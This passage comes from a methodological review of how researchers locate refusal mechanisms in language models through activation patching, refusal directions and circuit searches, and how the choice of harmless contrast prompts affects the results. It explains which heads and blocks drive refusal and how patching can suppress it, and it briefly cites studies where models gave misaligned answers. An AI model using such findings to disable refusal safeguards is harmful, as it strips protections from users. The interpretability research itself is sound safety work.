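Zhang and Nanda found that the partner can also change where a behaviour seems to take place. For prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they compared a partner that added random noise to the landmark's vectors with one that named a similar landmark. In the older model GPT-2 XL, patching the feed-forward blocks with the noisy partner gave a clear peak around layer 16, which almost disappeared with the other landmark. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

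Noise and swapped words also picked out different attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) in the task about John and Mary. With noise, one head seemed to hinder the correct answer, although earlier work had shown that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise had disrupted the head's normal behaviour, and they recommend swapping words instead. Noise exaggerated the peaks in some tasks, but in some arithmetic tasks the swapped words gave sharper peaks.

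### Six heads in one sentence frame

Arditi and Obeso ran an early patching experiment on refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat. They wrote 16 harmful requests (such as for a bomb or a gun) and 16 harmless ones (such as for a pie or a teddy bear), all of the form "Tell me how to make a …". They measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

The first experiment copied the residual stream from harmful runs into harmless ones, one layer and position at a time. Some of the strong effects were predictable. An early patch at the object's position in effect turns "pie" into "bomb", and a late patch at the last position copies the decision to refuse. A less predictable effect appeared in the early and middle layers at a chat-template token after the request. When patched there, the model refused but still treated the request as one about a pie, so the patch had carried over something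 other than the object's identity.

They traced most of this effect to attention heads and selected six. When they patched only these six at that token, the model offered to help with the pie but warned against harmful ingredients. It refused outright only when they doubled the heads' natural contribution.

Arditi later described the reverse tests in a reply to a reader of *Refusal mechanisms*. On harmful requests, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from a harmless run, and separately ablated the heads. The model still refused strongly both times. Arditi concluded that the heads are sufficient but not necessary for refusal, and that there must be other pathways.

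An OR gate would produce this result, but so could a model without any gates. Suppose that contributions to a score add up, that the model refuses whenever the score is above 0, and that the six heads account for 5 of the 10 points between the pie request (−4) and the bomb request (6). Denoising raises the pie request from −4 to 1, and the model refuses. Noising lowers the bomb request from 6 to 1, and the model still refuses. The heads look sufficient but not necessary, although they change the score by 5 points in both directions.

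The scores can distinguish the two explanations, because the normalised effect would be 0.5 in both directions in the additive model, but close to 0 for noising with an OR gate. Arditi reports only that the model still refused strongly, which suggests that the score didn't fall much and fits the OR gate somewhat better. The tests also differed in strength, because the researchers doubled the heads' contribution to get a clear refusal, but only removed the normal contribution in the reverse tests.

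All 32 requests use the same sentence frame, and all the harmful ones name a dangerous object. In preliminary tests with other prompt templates, Arditi and Obeso found similar results, with four refusal heads common to all the templates. The exact set of heads may therefore depend on the prompts, even if some heads matter across templates.

### Harm-detecting heads in six models

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, repeated this kind of exchange in six models and reported the size of the effect in both directions. They used 51 pairs of prompts of equal length that differ in one word, such as a request to explain how to make a bomb or a model from everyday items. They needed equal lengths to look for what they call harmful detection heads, in which the final token attends more to the harmful word than to the neutral word at the same position. A separate set, the refusal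 heads, writes along a refusal direction while the model generates its reply.

An experiment tested whether the detection heads drive the refusal heads. It swapped only the detection heads' output between the two runs of a pair, then measured how far the refusal heads' contribution moved towards its value in the other run.

| Model | Neutral output in the harmful run (noising) | Harmful output in the neutral run (denoising) |
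|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Llama 2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |

Because everything before the detection heads stays the same, the effect can't come from an earlier component that drives both sets of heads. This is good evidence that the detection heads influence the refusal heads in five of the models.

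Denoising has the larger effect in every model. If the contributions added up, the two columns would be equal, so they must interact. The larger effect of denoising suggests partial redundancy. When the detection heads carry a neutral signal in a harmful run, the refusal heads can apparently still get information about harm from elsewhere. Researchers who used only noising would have concluded that the detection heads play no part in Llama 3 and a modest part in Qwen3. Chu and colleagues suggest that the pathway in Llama 3 is more diffuse, and they note that the gap between its harmful and neutral runs is much smaller to begin with. All the percentages describe the refusal heads' contribution, not how often the models refused.

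To check that their results don't depend on the dataset, Chu and colleagues repeated the search for refusal heads on random subsets containing 80% of the pairs. They found mostly the same heads, with an average overlap of 0.79 to 0.97 depending on the model. But any two subsets share at least three quarters of their pairs, and every pair has the same one-word design. The check therefore shows that sampling error is small, but not whether a different kind of partner would lead to different heads.

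Another of their measurements suggests that the partner matters a good deal. In Qwen3, the refusal heads' average contribution was 0.976 on harmful prompts from AdvBench, 0.356 on harmless prompts that sound harmful, 0.259 on neutral prompts and −0.054 on maths problems. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts is therefore 0.62, 0.72 or 1.03, depending on which harmless set is the partner. A patch that lowered the contribution by 0.3 would account for 48%, 42% or 29% of that gap.

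### From attention to feed-forward blocks

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* traces the signal further, from attention to the feed-forward blocks, using 100 prompt pairs from JailbreakBench. Each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one that has a closely matched sentence structure, a looser match than a one-word change. The two prompts can differ in length because the researchers patch only at the last position before the reply.

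The researchers swapped one attention or feed-forward update at a time between harmful and harmless runs, in both directions. Patching updates from harmful runs into harmless ones generally raised the refusal score, and the reverse swap generally lowered it. They then patched a group of attention updates together while restoring the original updates of some later feed-forward blocks. If attention affects refusal through those blocks, restoring them should cancel much of the effect.

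Restoring a chosen set of later feed-forward blocks cancelled 65% of the patching effect in Qwen3-8B when the attention updates came from harmful prompts, and 69% when they came from harmless ones. The figures were 82% and 87% in Gemma-4-12B, but only 19% and 11% in Qwen3.5-9B. A control in three models restored later attention updates instead. It cancelled at most 19% of the effect and in two models made it larger, which supports the claim that feed-forward blocks carry much of the signal. The evidence on which feed-forward blocks matter is weaker, because restoring a random set of later ones in Gemma cancelled 74% and 84%, nearly as much as restoring the chosen set.

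The researchers also counted how many of the 100 replies in each direction were refusals and how many were answers, before and after patching the attention updates.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11, then 24 | 8, then 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11, then 39 | 7, then 16 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14, then 58 | 4, then 22 |

Here too, patching caused refusals more easily than it stopped them. This could be because of redundancy, or because the models' scores on the harmless prompts were closer to a threshold. However, patching hardly changed Qwen3.5-9B's replies, and when the models wrote out their reasoning first, patching at the start of the answer changed at most two replies in each direction.

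The first number in each cell also shows that the pairs don't always provide the intended contrast. Before any patching, Llama refused 11 of the harmless prompts and answered 8 of the harmful ones. In a pair containing one of these prompts, the model may treat both prompts alike despite their different labels.

### Patching in one direction

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse in three different ways and compared the results using patching. They took 256 pairs of prompts from the data of Arditi and colleagues, whose harmless prompts come from Alpaca, so the two prompts in a pair probably share little in topic or wording. They patched only from harmless runs into harmful ones (noising).

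In all but one of the trained models, patching the residual stream at the first layer already reduced refusal. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned concepts of harm before their safety training. But if a first-layer patch covers the words of the request, it more or less replaces one request with another, as when Arditi and Obeso's early patches turned "pie" into "bomb". Replacing a harmful request with a harmless one would reduce refusal even if the first layer contained no concept of harm.

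Nguyen and colleagues also describe two of their Gemma models as encoding refusal redundantly, because all the components they tested had similar effects, between 0.24 and 0.47. But the gate examples suggest that noising one redundant component should have little effect, since the others can compensate. Components that each remove about a quarter or more of the gap on their own look more like inputs to an AND gate. Patching the same components in the other direction would help distinguish redundancy from an AND gate.

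In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) describe noising with a closely matched pair: a request for the steps to build a bomb and the same request about a cake. They use a fast approximation to patching to rank features, which are patterns that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. The ranking depends on two possible first tokens of the reply, such as "I" and "Here". They note that this is only a proxy for refusal, which extends over many tokens, and that searching all the features often returned irrelevant ones.

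The search worked better when it was first limited to features that point in nearly the same direction as a refusal direction. That direction is computed from its own harmful and harmless prompts, so a second contrast determines which features the patching can find. If the harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, some topic features may pass the first step. Features that matter for refusal but lie far from the direction won't be tested.

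### Why a harmless donor is a needed control

A patch can change a model's behaviour just by disturbing its computation. If a researcher copies an activation from the bomb run into the pie run and the model refuses, the activation may have carried information about harm, or the model may refuse whenever something unexpected appears at that layer and position. Comparing the patched run with the ordinary pie run can't show which explanation is right, because only the patched run contains a foreign activation.

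The control is to insert an activation from another harmless run, such as a request for a bread recipe, at the same place. If the model still answers the question about pies, disturbing the activation isn't enough by itself to make it refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a case in which patching in an average harmless activation restored refusal to 100%, just as an average harmful one did, so the effect didn't depend on whether the activation came from harmful requests.

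The control also helps when the results are less clear-cut. Suppose the pie request scores −4, the bomb activation raises it to 1, and the bread activation raises it to −3. Inserting an activation from any other request accounts for one of the five points, and the difference between bombs and bread accounts for the other four. For noising, the corresponding control is an activation from another refused request. If patching a landmine activation into the bomb run stops the refusal, the patch has probably broken something other than the harm signal.

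Patching in both directions also gives some protection. In the experiments by Chu and colleagues and in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, harmless activations reduced the refusal signal in harmful runs, so the patches weren't simply pushing every run towards refusal. But a harmful run may react to a disturbance differently from a harmless one, and only a harmless donor directly tests how a harmless run reacts. A single prompt is a better donor for this test than an average over many, because the average may not resemble any state the model normally enters, and that alone could disrupt the run.

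## Do different results mean different mechanisms?

A model can contain many circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, and a search usually returns only one of them. So if a researcher pairs the bomb request with the pie request and finds one circuit, then pairs it with a factual question and finds another, the change of partner may not explain the difference. Two searches with the same kind of partner might also have returned different circuits.

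### Many answers to one question

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a network's behavior can have many mechanistic explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right output every time. These circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each. An interpretation matches a circuit's neurons with logic gates, such as AND and OR, in a way that fits the activations.

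A change of contrast can't account for these differences, because the question was the same throughout. The implications for a chat model are unclear, because it is both large and trained on many things. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several functions at once had fewer.

Different steering vectors can similarly have nearly the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors for their five traits, and the steered text hardly changed. This doesn't show that researchers can safely replace Alpaca with another contrast pool, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions rarely points along a direction the model uses, whereas an unmatched pool can add a topic component, which the model does use.

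### The same task with different words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, using a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. In the partner prompt, random words replace the second A B C, so there is nothing to copy. The search starts with the whole model and drops each connection whose activation can be replaced with its activation on the partner prompt without changing the output much.

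The experiment varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. The five conditions were four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a control that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. Extracting a circuit three times per condition, with newly sampled words each time, in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) gave 75 circuits. The table shows how much the circuits overlapped (connections shared by two circuits divided by all distinct connections in either) and how accurately they performed the task.

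| Model size | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In every model, circuits from different conditions overlapped less than circuits from the same condition, and the difference was statistically reliable. But two circuits for the same condition differed almost as much, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.03 when a circuit was used on another condition's words. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". A researcher who extracted just one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily have concluded that the model copies them in different ways.

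In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three extractions for the same condition. Yet in every model, circuits performed about as well on another extraction's data as on their own (the ratio was between 0.990 and 1.017). In the models above 70M, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy. But connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% in the 1.4B model, so the conditions share this core only loosely.

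To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on feed-forward blocks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

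### How strong is this evidence?

Some of the evidence is weaker than the averages in the table make it look. In the 1.4B model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger, and it didn't appear in a second task, in which models chose between "is" and "are".

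They also report that pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would match on 79% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, and two that are each right 96% of the time would match on 92%. If the circuits worked in the same way, we might expect them to fail on the same examples, but these figures give little sign that they do.

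In another test, they copied the residual stream at the last position from a run with one kind of word into a run with another. In the models above 70M, the model then gave the first run's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two runs came from the same band. These figures are for the layer where copying worked best, which was late in every model. By then the stream may already contain the word to be copied, just as a late patch from the bomb run can carry over a finished decision to refuse. The swap shows that the conditions represent the answer in the same way, but it is weaker evidence of how the model found it.

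For refusal, the experiment's most important limit is that every prompt differed from its partner in the same way. The partner lacked the repetition and was otherwise identical. A comparable change in a refusal study would be to replace pairs about weapons and foods with pairs about poisons and drinks, not to replace the harmless request with a statement or an empty prompt. The experiment shows that circuits can differ when the relation between prompt and partner stays the same, but it doesn't test what happens when that relation changes.

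The models are also small, have no safety training and performed tasks with one correct next word. Refusal may involve several mechanisms. The two-rule control shows only that the method can detect almost completely separate mechanisms, and the method might miss a difference between two that partly overlap.

### Evidence that points the other way

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied much more than the words. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for circuits that complete the sentences about John and Mary, using different combinations of seven choices that earlier researchers had made, including the partner prompt, the replacement value and the score. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. Mahale then summarized each circuit in a short standard statement of which layers contributed most and how many components were involved. These statements differed in 73% of pairs.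 In one of the two most common statements, early layers contributed most, and in the other, late layers did.

Fixing the type of partner prompt hardly reduced disagreement, and the statements still differed in 71% of pairs. Fixing the score lowered this to 59%. So on this task, the choice of partner was a minor source of disagreement compared with the choice of score.

Mahale argues that the circuits are not equivalent because their agreement on which examples they got right was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, so many of them hardly performed the task. The larger circuits were right up to 95% of the time, and their rare errors still didn't coincide. Makou and colleagues' agreement figures are also close to chance, so the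 two studies may have found much the same pattern and interpreted it differently. Unrelated errors could mean that the mechanisms differ, or just that cutting connections makes a model err unpredictably.

### Do refusal vectors share a circuit?

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found that zeroing different sets of weights can make a model refuse. The paper used integrated gradients and another attribution method to rank rows of a model's weights, each of which produces one number in a component's output. The two methods selected largely different rows. Setting either group to zero made models refuse requests involving hate and crime, while zeroing random rows in the same layers did not. Both methods used the same matched harmful and harmless prompts, so the choice of contrast can't explain why the rows differed. But the experiment increases refusal by removing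 parts of a model, so it doesn't show which parts normally produce refusal.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, looked for refusal circuits in five categories of harm and found that they overlapped substantially. For each harmful prompt, they compared a run where the prompt was followed by the opening of a refusal with one where it was followed by the opening of an answer. They took these openings from the same two lists for every category. The circuits may therefore overlap partly because they all respond to the difference between those lists, just as directions measured from the same harmless pool can look similar because they share that pool.

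*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) is the closest study to the question of changing a refusal direction. It compared three refusal vectors in a Gemma and a Llama model: a difference in means, a vector trained to make desired replies more likely, and a vector trained to make them more likely than undesired replies. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42. The study then traced the connections that carried each vector's effect from the steered layer to the reply. About a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect.

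The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more. This figure divides the number of shared connections by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives higher values than the measure Makou and colleagues used. On that measure, two circuits with a 90% overlap would score 0.82 if they were the same size, but only 0.22 if one were four times as large as the other. A better sign of similarity is that each vector kept most of its effect when restricted to a circuit found with another vector, while random circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10% of it.

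However, all three vectors came from the same contrast, with harmful prompts from the same four collections and harmless ones from Alpaca. The trained vectors used some extra prompts from the same sources. Cheng and colleagues also generated some of the training replies by steering the model with the difference-in-means vector, so the trained vectors weren't independent of it. The study is good evidence that the method of computing a vector matters less than the cosines suggest, but it provides little evidence about whether a vector computed with different harmless prompts would use the same circuit.

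Even a positive answer to that question would cover only the later part of the process, because all three vectors act at the same layer and the circuits include only what comes after it. Vectors that all lead to refusal might well share that part, which would also fit with the similar steering effects of directions for different kinds of refusal. The choice of harmless prompts could still affect which earlier components seem to detect harm.

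### Three explanations of a changed result

A refusal result can change with the contrast case for at least three reasons. The new contrast may test a different question, so that both results are right. One of the contrasts may have a confound, so that part of its result is unrelated to refusal. Or the two results may be equivalent descriptions of the same mechanism, and the search happened to find a different one each time. Three observations help to distinguish these explanations.

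| Explanation | Repeating the search with the same contrast | Testing each result on the other contrast | Swapping activations between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different question | Results agree with each other | At least one result loses accuracy | Swapping the parts that differ changes whether the model refuses |
| Confound | Results agree with each other | The result with the confound fails where the confound is absent | Swapping the parts that differ changes the score or the wording, but not whether the model refuses |
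| Equivalent descriptions | Results differ about as much as between contrasts | Both results work | Runs from the two contrasts can exchange activations without changing the outcome |

Repeating the search is the easiest of the three, but agreement between runs doesn't show that a result is right. Eswar and colleagues found that their most reproducible method for ranking rows was also the least accurate, and zeroing the rows it chose even lowered refusal.

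The transfer test has to keep only the connections in the circuit. Many studies keep every output of the chosen components, including connections that the search dropped. When Makou and colleagues did this with the connections found in all five conditions, accuracy in the 1.4B model rose by 0.85, so even a very incomplete circuit could pass the test. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, because it may just mean that one circuit is larger or, for probes like those of Son and colleagues, that the threshold is in the wrong place.

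These explanations can also be true together. Two circuits might answer different questions and still differ in some connections only because of the search.

### Applying the scheme to two refusal circuits

Suppose a researcher finds circuit A by pairing harmful requests for instructions with matched harmless ones, such as the bomb and pie requests. The researcher then finds circuit B by pairing the same harmful requests with factual questions, such as how many hours of sleep a person needs. Both searches use the same score, "Sorry" minus "Sure". Each circuit has 300 connections, and they share 120 of the 480 distinct connections, so the overlap is 0.25.

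The researcher first repeats both searches with new prompts of the same kinds. If two versions of A overlap by 0.7, and so do two versions of B, random variation in the search can't explain most of the difference between A and B.

The researcher then runs the transfer test. They keep one circuit's activations from the harmful run, give every other connection its activation from the harmless run, and measure how much of the gap in score remains.

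| | Pairs with harmless requests | Pairs with factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 90% | 55% |
| Circuit B | 85% | 90% |

The circuits are the same size, so size doesn't explain why B transfers better. Circuit A seems to lack something that matters when the partner is a factual question. The missing part might be a signal that the user wants instructions, since both prompts in each of A's pairs ask for them. But B's advantage might also come from a confound in the score. Answers to factual questions rarely begin with "Sure", so a component that only affects how a reply opens could change the score without affecting refusal.

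To find out, the researcher takes the 180 connections found only in B and swaps their activations between the bomb request and the question "When were bombs invented?", which the model answers. Both prompts mention bombs, but only one asks for instructions. If the model starts refusing the history question or stops refusing the bomb request, these connections carry a signal that affects refusal, and the two circuits are answers to different questions. If the score changes but the full replies show the same decisions, the confound is more likely. The researcher should test both directions, because a backup component could sustain the refusal in one of them.

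The conclusion would be different if two versions of A had also overlapped by only 0.25 and both circuits had recovered about 90% on both kinds of pair. The search would then most likely have found two equivalent descriptions, and the researcher would have no reason to present either circuit as the way the model refuses.

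## How should a study choose, report and test its contrast?

To tell a real difference between mechanisms from a chance difference between searches, a researcher needs a second contrast, repeated searches and a record of how they chose the prompts. No reporting standard for studies of refusal appears to require any of these. The closest guidance covers feature attribution, activation patching and steering in general.

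### What existing guidance covers

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. Researchers who follow it state the exact score they are attributing, what counts as a feature, which baseline they used and what replaces a missing feature. They also report a sanity check, such as whether randomizing the model's weights changes the attributions. If Yang and colleagues had followed such a list in their study of reasoning models, readers would know the baseline behind their ratios.

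Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their attributions as the only correct ones. Their checklist makes the choice of baseline visible but, unlike the decision-boundary rule of Morasso and colleagues, doesn't advise which one to choose. The checklist is only a proposal. It also leaves out circuits and similar work on a model's internal steps, so it doesn't cover most research on refusal.

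For patching, Heimersheim and Nanda advise exploring with narrow contrasts and confirming with broad ones, partly because narrow contrasts reduce denoising's tendency to find too few components and noising's tendency to find too many. To confirm a circuit, they suggest replacing everything outside it with activations from varied prompts and checking that the behaviour persists. They add that patching supports no claims about prompts outside the sets used.

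Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write that the field still has no standard system for checking experiments. They recommend patching with several sets of prompts and tracking how the outcome varies between them. They also warn that passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers who make causal claims to list the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For a refusal direction, one such assumption might be that the harmful and harmless prompts differ in nothing else that affects refusal. They report that none of 30 papers had a section for causal assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. A smaller audit of ten papers is better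 evidence because it also searched the main text. None of the ten had such a section, although six discussed some assumptions.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) introduced a six-step audit that is the closest thing to a standard for steering. The paper tried the audit on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and not on refusal. Before any testing, it set the strength of every direction so that each changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text by about the same amount. The same step would make refusal directions of different lengths comparable.

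### Crossing harm with request form

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". To find out which component depends on which word, they suggest replacing only "Nobel" in one set of prompts and only "Peace" in another. A crossed design extends this idea by including every combination of two properties, which for refusal could be harm and the form of the request.

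| | Command | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Tell me how to make a bomb" (*h*₁₁) | "How do you make a bomb?" (*h*₁₀) |
| Harmless | "Tell me how to make a pie" (*h*₀₁) | "How do you make a pie?" (*h*₀₀) |

Each *h* is the average activation over many prompts of that kind, with a variety of objects. The first digit is 1 for harmful prompts, and the second is 1 for commands. The researcher can then calculate three vectors:

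harm effect = ½[(*h*₁₁ − *h*₀₁) + (*h*₁₀ − *h*₀₀)]

form effect = ½[(*h*₁₁ − *h*₁₀) + (*h*₀₁ − *h*₀₀)]

interaction = (*h*₁₁ − *h*₀₁) − (*h*₁₀ − *h*₀₀)

The harm effect is the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts, calculated separately for commands and questions and then averaged. The form effect is the difference between commands and questions, calculated separately for harmful and harmless prompts and then averaged. The interaction is zero if harm changes the activation in the same way in both forms.

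Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the four averages are *h*₁₁ = (4, 4), *h*₁₀ = (0, 2), *h*₀₁ = (4, 0) and *h*₀₀ = (0, 0). The harm effect is then (0, 3) and the form effect is (4, 1). The interaction is (0, 2) because harm raises the second number by 4 in commands but by only 2 in questions.

A researcher who compared harmful commands with harmless questions would get *h*₁₁ − *h*₀₀ = (4, 4). This difference is always the sum of the harm effect and the form effect, and the researcher can't tell from the vector alone how much each contributes. Its cosine with the harm effect is 0.71.

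Real prompt collections usually mix the two forms. If 80% of the harmful prompts and 30% of the harmless ones were commands, the difference would be (2, 3.6), with a cosine of 0.87. If both sets had the same share of commands, the form effect would cancel out.

Matched commands also don't quite isolate harm. The difference *h*₁₁ − *h*₀₁ is the harm effect plus half the interaction, which is (0, 4) in this example. It has the right direction but is a third too long for prompts in general. In a real model, the interaction could point in a different direction from the harm effect, and a study that used only commands would then get the direction wrong too.

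*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how much a missing combination can matter. The original experiment compared harmless hidden instructions that fitted the model's assigned role with harmful ones that conflicted with it, so a reader could easily have attributed the effect to harm. The researchers later added the two missing kinds, harmful instructions that fitted the role and harmless ones that didn't. With all four, the conflict with the role accounted for the effect, and the confidence interval for harm included zero.

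The interaction can also account for most of the effect. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) crossed harmful or safe example text with a neutral framing or one that invited the model to imitate the text. In the sports domain, the model gave misaligned answers 53.9% of the time when the text was harmful and the framing invited imitation. With harmful text and neutral framing the figure was 1.6%, and with safe text it was zero under either framing. The interaction is therefore 52.3 percentage points. Neither content nor framing had much effect without the other, but the two main effects alone, about 28 and 26 points, might suggest that each contributes half.

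Researchers have to name the two properties carefully. If the questions were about history, such as "When were bombs invented?", they would no longer be harmful. The first property would then be mentioning a dangerous object, and a prompt would be harmful only if it also asked for instructions. A response to harm would therefore appear mostly in the interaction between the two properties.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) used a larger design of this kind in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They split harmful requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it) and a modifier (such as "step by step"). A language model then wrote eight versions of each request, one for every combination of parts present or made neutral. The researchers gave seven models a tool for fetching web pages and measured how often the models called it.

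On average, making the operation neutral changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the modifier. The effect of the operation ranged from −6 points in one model to 40 in another. These results suggest that what the user wants done often matters more than the topic. Tool calls are only a rough guide to refusal, however, because about a third of the calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn.

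### A robustness test for the harmless set

A crossed design works when a researcher already suspects a particular confound. To find out whether the choice of harmless prompts matters in general, they can recompute the direction with several harmless sets and compare the results.

1. Build at least three harmless sets of different kinds. One could contain everyday instructions, one could contain matched rewrites of the harmful prompts, and one could contain harmless requests that sound alarming.
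2. Put some prompts aside for testing, then split the rest of each harmless set at random into two halves. Pair each half with its own sample of harmful prompts and compute a direction.
3. Measure the cosine between the two directions from the same harmless set. This is the split-half agreement, and it shows how much the direction varies by chance.
4. Measure the cosine between directions from different harmless sets, using halves of the same size. Repeat with new random splits and average the results.
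5. Test every direction on the unused prompts from every set.

The directions being compared should not share any harmful prompts, because shared prompts would add the same sampling errors to both and make them look more alike. Even with separate samples, peculiarities of the source of the harmful prompts may make the directions agree, so a thorough study would also vary that source.

Suppose the cosines come out as follows. These numbers are invented, and the entries where a set meets itself are split-half agreements.

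| | Everyday | Matched | Alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Matched | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Alarming | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Chance errors lower the cosine between two sets even if the underlying directions are identical. If the errors are random and independent, dividing by the split-half agreements corrects for this:

corrected cosine = cosine between sets A and B / √(split-half A × split-half B)

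The corrected cosine between the directions from the matched and alarming sets is 0.94, so they are nearly the same apart from noise. The everyday direction has the highest split-half agreement, but its corrected cosine is only 0.63 with the matched direction and 0.57 with the alarming direction.

The researcher tests which direction is more useful by measuring how well each one ranks held-out harmful prompts above held-out harmless ones, since the cosines don't show this. The table gives invented AUCs for this test.

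| Direction from | Tested with everyday prompts | Tested with matched prompts | Tested with alarming prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday set | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Matched set | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Alarming set | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The direction from the everyday set works much worse on prompts from the other sets than on its own, which suggests that it relies partly on topic or vocabulary. The directions from the matched and alarming sets work almost as well on each other's prompts as on their own, so they are probably better measures of harm, though they could still share a confound.

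If the split-half agreements had been as low as the cosines between sets, it would be sensible to collect more prompts next. If all the corrected cosines had been above 0.9 and every AUC had been high, the choice of harmless set would hardly matter, at least among these three. For circuits, the researcher can follow the same steps, replacing the cosine with the share of connections the circuits have in common and the AUC with the transfer test that Makou and colleagues used.

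Real measurements cover part of this test. For 13 groups of prompts, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 between directions from repeated samples of the same group, compared with a typical 0.4 to 0.6 between directions for different kinds of refusal. But some groups were small, which raises the agreement between samples because they overlap. Two samples of 32 from a pool of 47 prompts must share at least 17. Most groups also used the same pool of harmless prompts, so these figures don't measure how much the directions would change with a different harmless pool.

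The number of prompts needed for a stable direction depends on the behaviour. Braun compared steering vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 question sets, cosine similarity to the 500-pair vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The smaller samples seem to have come from the same 500 pairs, so two independent samples would probably agree less.

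### Testing what the directions do

The researcher should also steer with each direction and ablate it, though similar steering effects are only weak evidence that two directions are alike. Luo and colleagues compared a sycophancy direction with 960 control directions in a Qwen model, all at matched strength. Control directions almost perpendicular to the sycophancy direction still had 26.5% of its effect on average. Those with a cosine similarity to it of about 0.3 had 73%, and those at about 0.5 had 85%.

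If refusal behaves similarly, the everyday and matched directions in the invented example could produce nearly the same refusal rates even though their cosine similarity is 0.55. The measurements come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact percentages may differ for other behaviours, layers or models.

Luo and colleagues also found a problem with a common control, in which a researcher randomly swaps the two members of each pair before averaging. The swapping is meant to remove the concept and keep everything else, but a quarter of these control directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. The four that outperformed the real direction all had cosines above 0.8. A refusal study that swaps harmful and harmless labels in this way should report the cosines, because readers may otherwise mistake a partial copy of the real direction for a neutral control.

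Another of their experiments shows why a study needs more than one kind of test prompt. They steered two models on 64 facts, with a user who was either wrong or right about each one, and scored the replies in two ways. When the user was wrong, steering raised the score for the correct answer in all four combinations of model and scoring method. When the user was right, it lowered that score in three of the four. In those three, steering may simply have made the model oppose the user. Similarly, a study that finds a direction that raises refusal of harmful requests should also test it on several kinds of harmless requests.

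### A short reporting list

Most of what a reader needs to know about a contrast fits in a small table. The right column describes an imaginary patching study.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The question, in "rather than" form | Why does the model open with "Sorry" rather than "Sure" for harmful commands, while it does the reverse for harmless commands with the same frame? |
| Prompt sources | 260 harmful commands from HarmBench; harmless versions written by a language model and checked by two people |
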